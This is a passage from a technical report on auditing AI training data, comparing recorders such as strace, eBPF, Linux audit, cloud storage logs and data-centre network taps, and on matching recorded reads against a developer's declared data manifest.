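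In a physics simulation with 4,096 processes, Recorder's trace took up 90 megabytes, compared with 12 for Darshan. Recorder slowed the program by at most about 3 percent. These figures may not apply to AI training. Recorder saves space by compressing regular patterns, such as writes at evenly spaced positions. Training programs usually read samples in shuffled order, and records of those reads would probably compress much less well.

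In *tf-Darshan*, Chien, Podobas and colleagues (2020) tested Darshan on actual training by attaching it to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. Short training runs took 10 to 20 percent longer, mostly because of processing after the recording stopped. In tests that only read files, the overhead was about 0.6 to 7 percent. An auditor should add up the bytes returned instead of counting reads, because TensorFlow opened about 128,000 image files in the experiment but made over 256,000 reads. It kept reading each file until a read returned nothing.

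### Tracing system calls with strace

Because strace records system calls directly, it works with any library a program uses. It uses ptrace, a debugging facility that stops a program at each system call so that another program can inspect it. Each entry shows the call, its arguments and its result, and options add the time, the process number and the file's path. Another option makes strace follow child processes, and NIO Bench used this to capture the image-loading workers. Users can generally run strace on their own programs without administrator rights.

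The main drawback of strace is that it slows the program, because each stop requires switching between the program, the kernel and strace. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* rates the efficiency of ptrace as poor. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) notes that eBPF, a Linux facility for running small checked programs inside the kernel, can add significantly less overhead because it avoids this switching. A process can also have only one ptrace tracer at a time, so engineers cannot attach an ordinary debugger to a program that strace is recording. strace is therefore better suited to a short test than to months of training.

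The number of entries in strace's output is a poor measure of how much data a program read or wrote. In NIO Bench, training a small network on a 3-megabyte table produced over a million system calls. strace also logged about 100,000 temporary files that existed for only milliseconds. Some came from programs that save checkpoints safely by writing a temporary file and then renaming it. An auditor who does not follow the renames will find gigabytes written to a file that no longer exists and a checkpoint that no program appears to have written.

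### The Linux audit system

Linux's built-in audit system can record chosen system calls or any access to chosen files. An administrator sets the rules, and a program called auditd writes the entries to disk. An entry typically shows the time, process, user, program, system call and result. If the call names a file, the entry also gives the path. A read call identifies its file only by a number that the kernel assigned when the program opened the file, so the auditor has to match each read with an earlier open. Recording must therefore start before the training program does.

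Many organizations already use the audit system for security, so a developer may accept it more readily than a new tool. But *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* reports that the system was designed for debugging and targeted audits, and is less efficient when events keep arriving at a high rate. It also does not record which container (an isolated environment for running a program) a process belongs to, and many clusters run each job in its own container. The audit system is a reasonable choice for watching a few sensitive files, such as a store of customer records that should see little traffic, but a poor one for recording every read in a training run.

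### eBPF programs in the kernel

With eBPF, an administrator can attach a small recording program to many points in the kernel. Before running it, the kernel checks that the program will finish and use memory safely. Whoever writes the program decides what each log entry contains. For a data audit, an entry should include at least the time, process, container, file, position in the file and number of bytes.

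Such a program can attach to a system call or to the checks that the kernel makes before it allows an operation such as opening a file. These checks belong to a framework called Linux Security Modules (LSM).

*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* measured how much extra processor time four types of eBPF program used on a 24-core machine. Tracepoint programs attach to fixed points that the kernel's developers provide. Kprobe programs can attach to nearly any kernel function but interrupt the processor each time they run. Tracing programs attach to similar functions without the interrupt, and LSM programs attach to the kernel's security checks. The file workload wrote 50,000 files of 512 kilobytes each and had up to 500 open at once.

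| Type of eBPF program | At the system call, start only | At the security check, start only | At the security check, with the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing | 8.12% | 7.01% | 10.01% |
| Tracepoint | 8.63% | Cannot attach | Cannot attach |
| Kprobe | 9.10% | 8.99% | 12.99% |
| LSM | Cannot attach | 7.27% | 7.27% |

A recorder must log the outcome of each call because the kernel may refuse the request. If it logged only the start, a refused attempt to open a forbidden file would look like a successful one, which could wrongly refute a claim of "not used". An LSM program can run after all the other security checks, so it needs to attach only once. The other program types must attach a second time, at the end of the operation, to record the outcome.

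The researchers conclude that LSM programs are the best basis for this kind of recording. However, they can't record byte counts, because the security check happens before the read, when the kernel does not yet know how many bytes it will return. An auditor who needs byte counts could sensibly combine an LSM program that records which files a program opens with a tracing program that records the result of each read. The security checks also have gaps. According to the same study, earlier researchers found that some ways of moving data between programs in Linux 4.3, including pipes, bypassed them. Linux has since added some of the missing checks.

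The overhead figures come from a stress test in which the recorders logged file creation, whereas a training program opens a few large shards and reads from them millions of times. The advantage of the security checks may also be smaller for reads. In the stress test, programs attached to the system call had to inspect 100,000 opens to find the 50,000 that created a file, while the security check ran only for new files.

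Recording only selected containers can reduce the overhead. The researchers ran two identical containers and recorded only one. On the file workload, the LSM program's overhead was 7.89 percent when the kernel ran it only for the chosen container, 8.55 percent when the program did the filtering itself, and 9.55 percent when a later program discarded the unwanted entries. The first method needs Linux 6.0 or later. Filtering also reduces coverage, because an unrecorded container on the same machine could read the data without leaving an entry, so the auditor should still log the start of every container and program on the machine.

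### Event loss

A recorder can also miss events that it was set to capture. Kernel recorders write events to a buffer in memory, and another program moves them to disk. Mao, Ujcich and Ma (2027) explain in *No Provenance Left Behind* that the buffer overflows if this program does not get enough processor time. In their tests, 39 to 98 percent of events were lost under existing Linux schedulers, which divide processor time among programs. No events were lost under a scheduler they had designed to prevent this.

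*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* also measured event loss, using workloads that produced a known number of events. eAudit lost no events, although it recorded 81 system calls. Its overhead was 12 percent on the file workload and 5.9 percent on a network workload. The other four systems, CamFlow, ProvBPF, ConProv and SPADE, turn events into graphs of how files and processes affected one another. They lost 90 to 100 percent of events in most workloads. CamFlow lost none in a test that repeatedly started programs, but its overhead was 45 percent on the file workload.

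A plausible explanation for the difference is that eAudit writes out a compact stream of calls, with a separate buffer for each processor core, and leaves the building of graphs for later. An auditor can also postpone the analysis, since a data audit does not need it while training is running. Mao and colleagues caution that even eAudit can overflow if it gets too little processor time, so a complete record in one test does not guarantee a complete record in another.

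These were stress tests too, and language-model training may be easier to record. The ZAYA1 run described earlier used 4,096 sequences every 2.5 seconds. If the program made five system calls for each sequence, the cluster would make about 8,000 calls per second, spread over many machines. At 100 bytes per entry, the log would grow by about 71 gigabytes a day. Image training and data preparation can produce much larger logs, because they may involve millions of small files.

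The auditor should measure event loss during the audit. A test program can read a known number of files at random times, including the busiest ones, such as when the run saves a checkpoint. The proportion of these reads missing from the log estimates the loss under real conditions. The recorder should also count the events it drops and save that count with the record. If it dropped a million events on a day when the developer claims that nobody opened a certain archive, the auditor cannot use that day's record to confirm the claim.

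### Memory-mapped datasets

Even a recorder that logs every system call can miss most reads of a training set, because programs read memory-mapped files without read calls. The program makes one system call to map a shard. After that, whenever it accesses a part that is not yet available, the processor triggers a page fault and the kernel supplies the data. Honest developers use memory mapping because it is fast and convenient.

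Elezabawy (2026) measured this effect in a university seminar project, *Tracing IO in Large Language Model Pretraining on HPC*. He trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four H100 GPUs with Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's framework for training large models. The training data was about 5 gigabytes of tokens, stored like the Apertus data as a token file and an index file. He tested nine combinations of sequence length and batch size, each with memory mapping and with ordinary reads.

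With memory mapping, the recorder logged about 9,846 file events in each of the nine runs, however much data the model used, so an auditor could not have told the largest configuration from the smallest using those logs alone. Over half of the events were writes, mainly of checkpoints. With ordinary reads, the count rose from 133,037 in the smallest configuration to 906,600 in the largest, 92 times as many as with mapping.

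This gap was known by 2020, when Chien and colleagues noted that Darshan could record the mapping calls of Caffe, an older framework, but not what happened inside the mapped file. Memory mapping is also common outside Megatron-LM. For example, Hugging Face's Datasets library normally maps its prepared data files.

The gap matters more for some claims than for others. A program has to open a file before mapping it, so a recorder that logs opens and mapping calls still captures the file's name and the size of the mapped part. This log is enough to refute a claim that the training program never touched a certain shard. It can also support the claim if the coverage is complete and the forbidden data could only have been in that shard. The log does not show how much of the file the program used, in what order, or how often.

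Hooks in the data-loading code can fill in these details. Elezabawy added DFTracer hooks to seven parts of Megatron-LM, including the function that fetches samples from a mapped file, and the hooks recorded each fetch. He had to start the recorder separately in the worker processes, which would otherwise have logged nothing. The auditor can check the hooks' log against the kernel's list of mapped files, but the details still come from code that the developer controls.

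Tools such as Sysdig can also recover some of the missing information by recording page faults. A page is usually 4 kibibytes, which holds 1,024 tokens at four bytes each, but the kernel often maps neighbouring pages at the same time, typically up to 64 kibibytes. If each fault covered that much, reading all 63 terabytes of the Apertus shards once would produce about a billion entries. Reading a page again usually causes no new fault while the page stays mapped. Page faults therefore show roughly which parts of a file a program touched, but not how many times it trained on them.

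The simplest solution is to turn off memory mapping, which Megatron-LM has an option to do. Every fetch then produces ordinary system calls, but loading is slower. In Elezabawy's largest configuration, time spent in the data loader rose from 43.1 to 255.5 seconds. Training may slow down less than this, because loaders can fetch data in advance while the GPUs are busy. A developer might still refuse to turn off memory mapping for a whole run but accept it for short periods that the auditor chooses. The auditor could use those periods to check whether the hooks record the right amounts, then use the hooks for the rest of the run.

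### Reads that avoid ordinary system calls

Some programs request data from the kernel without making a separate system call for each read. With io_uring, a newer Linux interface, a program puts requests in a queue that it shares with the kernel. One system call can submit many requests, and in one mode the program can add requests without making a call each time. NIO Bench reports tracing every file-related call, but the 15 calls it lists do not include the one that submits io_uring requests. DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library, uses an older asynchronous interface to move weights and optimizer data between memory and local drives.

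An eBPF program attached to the kernel's security checks narrows this gap, because asynchronous reads of ordinary files also pass through them. The kernel also has tracepoints for io_uring that report the result of each request, which the auditor can use to get the number of bytes transferred. If the training software does not need io_uring, an administrator can disable it on recent kernels.

Data can also travel directly from storage to a GPU. NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage avoids the usual copy in the host machine's memory, and NVIDIA's data-loading library DALI can use it for some file types. The program still opens the file through the kernel, so the auditor gets the file's name, but a recorder that captures only ordinary reads misses the transfer. To record it, the auditor can attach an eBPF program to the function in NVIDIA's library that requests the data. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry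 Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* lists the uprobe, a variant of the kprobe type that can attach to functions outside the kernel. NVIDIA's software also keeps transfer statistics that the auditor can compare with the record.

Other storage systems bypass the kernel's file system. DAOS, a storage system for supercomputers, has a client library that can exchange data with storage servers through the network card without making a system call for every read. Kernel recorders may then miss both the names and the sizes of what the program reads. Darshan has a module for DAOS, but administrators have to turn it on when they install Darshan.

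Object storage causes a similar problem. The network connection is usually encrypted, so a kernel recorder can log the server's address but not which items the program requested. A hook in the storage client can record their names. The storage service can also keep its own log, which does not depend on the training machine.

An auditor can find most of these gaps before the run starts by reviewing the training configuration and the software on the machines. A short trial in which the program reads a known amount of data is also worthwhile. If the recorder captures only a small fraction of that data, the program is probably using one of these routes, and the auditor can still add another recorder or ask the developer to change a setting.

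### Choosing a recorder

To check a claim that a program did not read certain files, the auditor should start with eBPF programs that record file opens and mapping calls on every machine in the cluster. Each machine has its own kernel, so leaving one out creates a gap. To check a claim about how much data the program read, or in what order, the auditor also needs hooks that record each sample, and ordinary reads during at least part of the run to check the hooks.

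Seccomp, a Linux facility that allows or blocks system calls, has difficulty telling access to one file from access to another, as *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* points out. Comparing snapshots of the file system can help check claims about deletion, but reads generally leave no trace in a snapshot, and files created and deleted between two snapshots don't appear in either.

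| Method | Who installs it | Known cost | What it misses in an honest setup | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hooks in the training code | The developer's engineers | Probably small; NIO Bench gives no figure | Programs and workers without hooks | Quantity and order of samples, including from mapped files |
| Preloaded library (Darshan, Recorder) | The user who starts the job | At most about 3% in a simulation; 0.6–20% with TensorFlow | Statically linked programs, reads of mapped files, and some Python workers with Darshan | Volume per file when the developer cooperates |
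| strace | The user who starts the job | High, but NIO Bench gives no figure | Reads of mapped files; details of asynchronous reads | Short trials to test other recorders |
| Linux audit system | An administrator | High when there are many events | Reads of mapped files; container names | Access to a few sensitive files |
| eBPF on system calls | An administrator | 8–9% in the file stress test, without outcomes | Reads of mapped files; many asynchronous reads | Bytes returned by ordinary reads |
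| eBPF on security checks | An administrator | 7–13% in the file stress test | Byte counts, later reads of mapped files, and storage that bypasses the kernel | Which files each program opened or mapped |

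## Recording at the storage service and the data-centre network

The developer runs the training machines, and anyone with administrator rights can stop a recorder on them. A cluster of thousands of machines also needs a working recorder on each one. An auditor can reduce both problems by recording at the storage service that supplies the data, or on the cables that carry it. A storage service answers requests from every machine, so its log can cover the whole cluster. It also receives some requests that a kernel recorder misses, such as those for memory-mapped shards on a shared file system, and it can count their bytes.

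An auditor cannot determine from a storage log alone why data was read. The log might show that a 22-gigabyte Apertus shard went to a certain machine on a certain night, but not whether the training program used it, a filter discarded it or a backup program copied it. Many logs identify only the account and network address behind a request, and several programs may share an account. Storage logs are therefore most useful for showing that data was not used. If a complete log shows that nobody fetched an archive, no program trained on that copy of the archive.

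### Access logs in the large clouds

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers two logs for S3, its object storage service. One is the server access log, which a customer can turn on for a bucket (S3's container for stored items) to get a detailed entry for each request. AWS warns in *Logging requests with server access logging* that it delivers these entries on a best-effort basis. An entry may arrive late, twice or never, and the logs are "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". AWS adds that losses are rare, so the logs can support claims about volume, but they cannot prove that nobody read certain customer records.

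The other log is CloudTrail, which covers activity across a customer's whole account. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* recommends it over the server logs, and it is better protected against tampering. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that AWS can hash every log file it delivers. Each hour, it also writes and signs a digest file containing the hashes of that hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest. An auditor with the public key can then detect any later change or deletion. If AWS delivered no log files in a given period, the auditor can confirm that too.

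This protection starts only when AWS delivers a log file, so it cannot reveal a read that CloudTrail never logged. According to AWS's *logging data events with cloudtrail*, CloudTrail does not log reads and writes of stored items unless the customer turns this on, at extra cost. The tamper protection is on by default for new logs that customers set up in the web console, according to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*. A developer who accepts the defaults therefore gets a tamper-protected log that contains no reads of training data. Customers can also restrict logging to items whose names start in a certain way, so the auditor needs both the log and its settings for the whole period.

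Google Cloud also leaves its log of data access off by default, because such logs can be very large, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. Customers cannot turn off the log of administrative changes described in Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*. Google offers separate usage logs, which record the number of bytes sent in response to each request. Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* gives a single command that switches them off. Because the command changes the bucket's settings, it should leave an entry in the administrative log. An auditor could then see when the usage logs stopped, but not what anyone read afterwards.

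Microsoft's cloud, Azure, does not collect logs of operations on stored data until the customer creates a "diagnostic setting", according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*. Reads, writes and deletions are separate log categories. In one support case on Microsoft's website, reads and writes reached the customer's log normally but deletions never appeared. This is only one case, but an auditor can easily test for the problem by deleting a dummy file and checking the log for the deletion.

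| Log | On by default | Delivery | Deletions by automatic rule | Other points for an audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S3 server access logs | No | Within a few hours, best effort | Logged | Includes item sizes; no built-in check for altered log files |
| CloudTrail, reads and writes | No | About every 5 minutes | Not logged | Signed hashes of log files; no field for item size |
| Google data access logs | No | Within seconds | Not logged | No entries for access to public items |
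| Google usage logs | No | Hourly | Logged | Includes bytes sent; also covers public items |

An auditor may need both of a provider's logs, since each has gaps that the other fills. Their size is a weak reason to leave them off during language-model training. Fetching the 63 terabytes of Apertus shards once, in 8-megabyte pieces, would take about 7.9 million requests. At a kilobyte per entry, the log would take up about 8 gigabytes.

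Google also lets a program attach up to four custom labels to each request, such as a job name. A developer could use these to mark which reads belonged to the main training run, which would restore some of the missing information about purpose. But because the developer chooses the labels, they don't prove what a read was for.

### Counters in parallel file systems

Supercomputers and many training clusters use a parallel file system, which spreads files over many servers so that thousands of machines can read at once. Lustre, a widely used open-source example, keeps file names and folders on metadata servers and file contents on storage servers. An administrator can set the servers to count reads, writes and bytes separately for each job. A training run like ZAYA1's, which needs 27 megabytes per second, should add about 2.3 terabytes a day to its job's byte count.

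These counters have practical limits as evidence. The machine that sends a request also supplies the job's label, so the developer controls the label. By default, the servers discard a job's counters after the job has been idle for ten minutes, so someone has to collect them regularly. Large files are often split across several storage servers, and the auditor has to add up the counts from all of them.

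The counters also give totals per job rather than per file. Lustre can separately log changes to files, such as creation, deletion and renaming, and an administrator can have it log file opens too. Together, the two records show which datasets a job opened and how much it read in total, but not how much it read from each, unless it opened only one. Hooks in the training code could record how much the job read from each dataset, and the server totals would then provide an independent check on the hooks.

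### Repeated reads and caches

Suppose a program trains on a 10-terabyte dataset four times. If the machines keep nothing between passes, the storage service sends 40 terabytes. If they keep the whole dataset on their local drives after the first pass, the service sends only 10 terabytes, and the other three passes don't appear in its log. If the drives can hold only part of the dataset, the total is between 10 and 40. An auditor who divides bytes sent by bytes per token could therefore underestimate the amount of training by a factor of four, even if the developer is honest.

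The total can also be too high if machines reread data after a crash, repeat transfers, or each fetch their own copy of a shard. The storage log is more dependable on dates, because a program cannot train on a copy before someone has fetched it. If a complete log shows that nobody fetched a dataset before March, that supports a claim that the developer first used it in March, provided the developer had no other copy.

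The auditor can find out how much a cache hides by asking the developer to empty it and turn it off for a few agreed hours, then comparing storage traffic with traffic during normal operation. The auditor also has to know which caches exist. Google sells one called Anywhere Cache, and its administrative log shows when a customer creates, pauses or disables it. A cache that the developer builds from ordinary local drives would not appear in that log, so the auditor would need a list of drives and a recorder on the machines to find it.

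### Checking that data is gone

Developers often delete old data by giving the storage service a rule, such as "remove anything in this bucket after 30 days". AWS CloudTrail and Google's data access log, which are better suited to continuous auditing, do not record these automatic deletions, but S3's server logs and Google's usage logs do. If a developer kept its promise to remove user uploads within 30 days by using such a rule, an auditor who looked only at CloudTrail or the data access log would find no deletions.

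A logged deletion does not show that the data has gone. Google Cloud offers "soft delete", which lets a customer restore items for a period after deleting them. If a customer has turned on versioning in S3, an ordinary deletion hides the item but leaves the earlier version in storage. A snapshot, a copy of a disk or file system as it was at one moment, can keep a file that no longer appears in its folder. Backups may be in another account or on tape. Some companies delete backups by destroying the encryption key, so the auditor has to ask who else held the key.

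Access logs can help an auditor find copies. When a customer copies an item inside Google's storage, Google Cloud writes one entry for the read and one for the write, and records the destination bucket. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* shows that Azure's logs list copies and snapshots as named write operations. An auditor can follow each copy from the original item to its destination, then look for copies of the copies. This search misses copies made before logging began, and those made by a program that fetched the data and wrote it elsewhere under a new name.

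An inventory covers some of these cases because it lists what is in storage when it is taken, however it got there. The large cloud providers can produce one with each item's name and size. The auditor should take one inventory at the start of the audit and another at the end. The first list, plus the items that programs created and minus those that users or rules deleted, should match the second. If an item appears only in the second list and no log entry records its creation, the log is incomplete. Both inventories should include old versions, soft-deleted items and snapshots, or the comparison will miss the copies most likely to survive.

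A list of names will not reveal renamed copies, so the auditor also needs hashes of the contents. Hashes still miss any version that a program has altered. The identifiers that cloud services attach to stored items are not always simple hashes of the contents, so the auditor may need to calculate hashes separately.

Google's storage logs provide a cruder check by recording each bucket's average size over a day. If someone keeps 10 terabytes in a bucket for one hour and then deletes it, the daily average rises by only about 0.42 terabytes. Nobody would notice that increase in a bucket whose size normally varies by that much. Daily averages can show that a large dataset stayed in storage for weeks, but they are of little use for finding temporary copies.

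### The cloud provider as recorder

A cloud provider has no obvious reason to hide one customer's reads, and falsifying logs would put its business with every other customer at risk. It also has a financial reason to count requests correctly, because it charges for many of them. AWS says its usage reports may include requests that are missing from the server access logs, so an auditor can compare the number of billed requests with the number of log entries. A large difference would show that the log is incomplete, though the bill would not identify the missing requests.

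The provider is not always independent of the developer, though. Google develops its own models and stores data in its own data centres, so for those models the provider and the developer are the same company. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI. A finding that a large customer had misled the public could cost the provider revenue and reduce the value of its investment. These ties do not show that a provider would alter a log, but an auditor should disclose them and not treat the provider as neutral.

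A more ordinary problem is that the customer decides what the provider records and where the log goes. A developer can leave logging off, limit it to one bucket, or keep the only copy in an account that its own staff administer. The audit agreement can prevent this by requiring the provider to send the log straight to the auditor. CloudTrail can deliver logs to another customer's account, and Google's logging service can route entries to third parties. Logs reveal file names and traffic patterns that a developer may consider secret, so both sides would still have to agree on what the auditor may see.

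### Taps on the links between chips

Some developers own their data centres, so no outside provider can keep the log. An auditor could instead attach a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes taps among six largely independent ways for states to check each other's AI development. Devices that both sides had vetted would intercept the data that AI chips exchange, and a separate, secured cluster would check whether the traffic fits the work the developer declared.

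Traffic between the chips is hard to use in a data audit because, during training, it consists mainly of intermediate results and corrections to the weights (gradients) rather than readable text. To link this traffic to particular documents, the auditor would have to repeat part of the training to calculate what traffic those documents should have produced.

Baker and colleagues also expect serious engineering difficulties. Tapping all communication between chips would require changing hardware that is often proprietary or built into the same package as the chips. Taps placed farther away are easier to install but see less of the traffic. Encrypted traffic is useless to the auditor without the key, and sharing the key could weaken the developer's security. A small margin of error might require a separate tap or sensor for every AI chip, which would mean producing millions of devices. They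 conclude that checks from outside the chips suit situations where a fairly small amount of undeclared computing does not matter. Such checks are therefore unsuitable for verifying a promise to exclude a few dangerous documents.

Restricting the traffic is simpler than analysing it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow link would be fast enough for the text that a chatbot reads and writes, but too slow for the gradients that many such groups would have to exchange to train a large model together. This could limit the size of training runs, but it would do little to verify claims about data, because reading training text takes so little bandwidth that a link too slow for gradients could still carry undeclared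 data.

### Fingerprinting traffic at the edge of the site

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for a tap at the edge of a data centre. The design is meant for international agreements that require a data centre's owner to show that it did no undeclared work. Like MIRI's design, it relies on a device that hashes all traffic at the site's edge and on later challenges to the owner. The owner and the inspectors don't need to trust the same processor, because each side can watch the other's equipment through passive splitters that divide the light in an optical cable.

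Traffic from outside normally arrives encrypted, and a gateway just inside the data centre decrypts it. The device sits between that gateway and the internal network so that it can hash the readable contents. If the owner also encrypts internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the owner must store the keys so that a secure facility can decrypt the traffic later.

Next, the device cleans each packet's header, which contains addresses and other control information. The sender can choose some of these values freely and could use them to hide a message. For example, a client could signal one bit by connecting from port 5000 instead of port 5001, which at 1,000 connections per second would carry about 10 megabytes a day. The device therefore replaces such values with random ones, sets unused padding to zero, and keeps a table of the replacements so that replies still reach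 the right program. Packet timing could also carry a message, so the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

If one side chose the random values alone, it could hide a message in them. Each side therefore contributes a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. The device combines the two numbers into a value that neither side could have chosen by itself. Both sides can use their splitters to check that the device used the right values.

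A separate processor hashes the contents of the packets, in groups whose size the two sides agree on. Only the hashes go to the inspectors, over a dedicated fibre. The owner receives a copy of everything sent over that fibre and can confirm that no readable data leaves with the hashes. Both sides can record when each hash arrives, so the owner cannot later change its date.

The owner has to store the originals, because nobody can recover them from the hashes. The owner must also record which inputs and outputs went into each hash. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one output token. If two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the remaining 40 go into the next hash.

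When the inspectors challenge the first hash, the owner sends both prompts and the relevant parts of the answers to a secure facility, which rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. The inspectors learn whether the hashes match without reading the contents. The facility can then repeat the computation to check that the declared model produced the answers. The inspectors can detect widespread misreporting by challenging a random sample of the hashes.

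### What the design would cost and what it assumes

To estimate storage, Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. A chatbot service often sends each token in its own package of about 200 bytes, so the site would send out 40 gigabytes per second. Storing a year of the originals would take about 1.26 million terabytes. The bare hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. This estimate excludes spare copies and the servers to hold the drives.

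Hashing every packet separately would require inspectors to store another 200 petabytes a year. One hash per 100 packets would cut this to 2 petabytes and also protect the contents better. If a hash covered just one token, inspectors could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and use them to look up the original text. The paper therefore recommends putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing more packets together. Its storage totals are deliberately pessimistic, and compression or more efficient packaging could reduce them by several orders of magnitude.

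The hashing itself needs little hardware. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that part of one programmable chip costing about $4,000 or less could hash 410 gigabits per second, more than the roughly 320 gigabits per second their example site sends out. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

No working device exists yet. The design combines parts that companies use elsewhere, such as the taps that record trades at stock exchanges, but according to the paper, the whole arrangement still needs testing. A Python simulation handled only about 39 megabits per second, although the paper cites other software and hardware that run far faster. The design also depends on physical monitoring of the site, because a hidden cable or radio link would bypass the device.

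Hidden messages in the model's answers remain a larger leak than anything left in the headers. A secure facility that repeats a computation has to tolerate some hardware noise, as in Shavit's scheme, and a dishonest owner could use that tolerance to encode about 0.1 bits per token. At a site with 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, this would total 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. The paper suggests making the computation exactly repeatable, which some recent systems already do under fixed conditions.

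### What changes for training data

Cankaya and colleagues focus on a service that answers customers, where traffic flows all year and is mostly outgoing. Training data, by contrast, may enter the site only once. The 63 terabytes of Apertus shards would pass through a connection of 100 gigabits per second in about 84 minutes. If an auditor installed the device the next day, it would capture none of that data, even if training went on for months. An audit therefore has to begin before the data arrives, or start with an inventory and hashes of everything already on the site. The guards would also have to check hard drives that people carry in, since three 28-terabyte drives would hold the whole dataset.

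Total volume would not help the auditor find such a delivery, because in the example above the site sends out about 20,000 times as much data in a year as the Apertus shards contain. The auditor would have to examine the incoming transfers, and the paper's design places no limit on information hidden in them. Someone could disguise incoming training text as customer prompts. The device would hash it and the owner could produce matching originals, so the owner would pass the challenge unless the auditor also examined what the prompts contained and which programs later read them.

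Encryption also works differently when the developer collects data. The gateway in the design decrypts connections that customers open to the service, but when a crawler inside the site downloads a web page, the encrypted connection normally ends at the crawler, deeper inside the network. The developer would have to either send downloads through another gateway that decrypts them before they reach the device or keep the keys for every download.

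In other respects, training data is easier to check. No model computed the incoming files, so the secure facility only has to confirm that the original matches its hash and then search the text. If the device hashed whole files instead of groups of packets, an auditor with a copy of a book could hash it and look for a match. A match would be useful evidence that the book had entered the site, but it would not show that a model had trained on it. A developer might object that the hashes reveal its sources.

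The duty to keep originals can also conflict with promises to delete data. A developer that has promised to delete user uploads within 30 days cannot keep them for a year to answer challenges. It could delete the uploads and leave their hashes with the auditor, but then nobody could check what data the hashes stood for. The two sides would have to agree on a shorter retention period for such data and finish any challenges before it ended.

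A tap at the network's edge would also miss most of the text used in reinforcement learning. It would capture requests to outside services, such as the cloud service that tested code for Olmo 3, but not the answers that stayed within the cluster.

Cankaya and colleagues allow for taps at other points in the network, and an auditor of training data would probably want one between the storage system and the training machines. That tap would capture the prepared shards, rather than raw web pages, as the machines fetched them. At ZAYA1's pace, one hash for every batch would add only about 1.1 megabytes a day. The developer would already have the original data in its training files, but to reproduce the hashes it would also have to record the order in which the machines fetched the data. Any repeated reads from local drives would still bypass the tap.

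## Comparing the recorded data with the declared data

After a training run, the auditor has the developer's manifest and an access record from the training machines, the storage service or both. The auditor first compares the two file by file, and can then use total volume, computing time and random samples of the content to look for undeclared data that file matching missed.

### Matching files to the manifest

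The auditor computes the hash of every file that the training program opened and looks for it in the manifest. Most recorders log a path and a byte count but no hash, so the auditor has to hash the files separately, ideally from a copy frozen before the run starts. Otherwise someone could replace a file after the program read it. At one gigabyte per second, hashing 24 terabytes takes less than seven hours, which is short compared with weeks of training.

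Some files will be in the record but not in the manifest. Most of these will be software, settings, checkpoints or text used to measure progress, and the developer has to explain the rest. Other files will be in the manifest even though no program opened them, which matters if the developer claims to have trained on them.

Some manifests are precise enough for this comparison. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes Metis-1.6, two small language models that a single researcher built. Their pretraining data consists of 806 hashed shards with 804,755,808,835 tokens, and the exact counts for three phases add up to that total. The larger model took 219,280 training steps and the smaller one 191,870. If their batches held 896 and 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, respectively, both runs processed exactly 804,761,108,480 tokens. These batch sizes are a guess, but the two totals are unlikely to match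 by coincidence. If the guess is right, each run processed 5.3 million more tokens than the manifest lists, perhaps padding or repeated text that filled the last batches. An auditor should still ask what the extra tokens were, since they could include many test questions.

The Metis manifest also covers only pretraining, and the auditor needs a manifest for every stage. After pretraining, each model trained on about 18 billion tokens of long documents and 200 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, roughly a fifth of its total.

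*Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives more detail for one part of training. It lists how many tokens the run consumed from each dataset in each long-context phase, when the model learned from longer sequences. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the Biomed-Enriched dataset supplied 509.7 million tokens at a sequence length of 32,768 and none at 131,072. An auditor could disprove that zero by finding a single recorded read of the dataset in the 131,072 phase. Large runs can also be documented in detail, as *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) does by reporting token counts by source for every stage of a 26.68-trillion-token curriculum.

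A mismatch may be an honest mistake. In the Metis project, the settings file named an optimizer called AdaMuon, but the training program never read that line and used a different optimizer for all of pretraining. The training error didn't reveal the problem, and Vollmer found it only by auditing the program and its checkpoints. A settings file could also name a dataset that the program never reads, so the auditor should compare the manifest with the recorded reads, not with the settings.

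The developer may also have listed the wrong version of the data. In a notice on its *Dolma 3 Pool*, Ai2 says that this collection of over 9 trillion tokens is the data before sampling and mixing, and directs anyone interested in Olmo 3's training data to another collection. That collection is a reconstruction, so it may not match the original shards byte for byte. A useful manifest has to list the shards that the training program will open.

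Training software can produce part of the manifest automatically. MaxText, an open-source training library from Google, builds an index that lists each file's path and token count, along with totals and a fingerprint. The fingerprint appears to cover only the index, not the files' contents. If so, someone could replace a file with another that has the same token count without changing the fingerprint, so the auditor would still have to hash the files.

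### Calculating the expected volume

A matching hash shows that the program opened a listed file, but not how much of it the program read or how often. For that, the auditor compares the recorded bytes with an estimate:

expected bytes read = tokens × bytes per token × passes over the data

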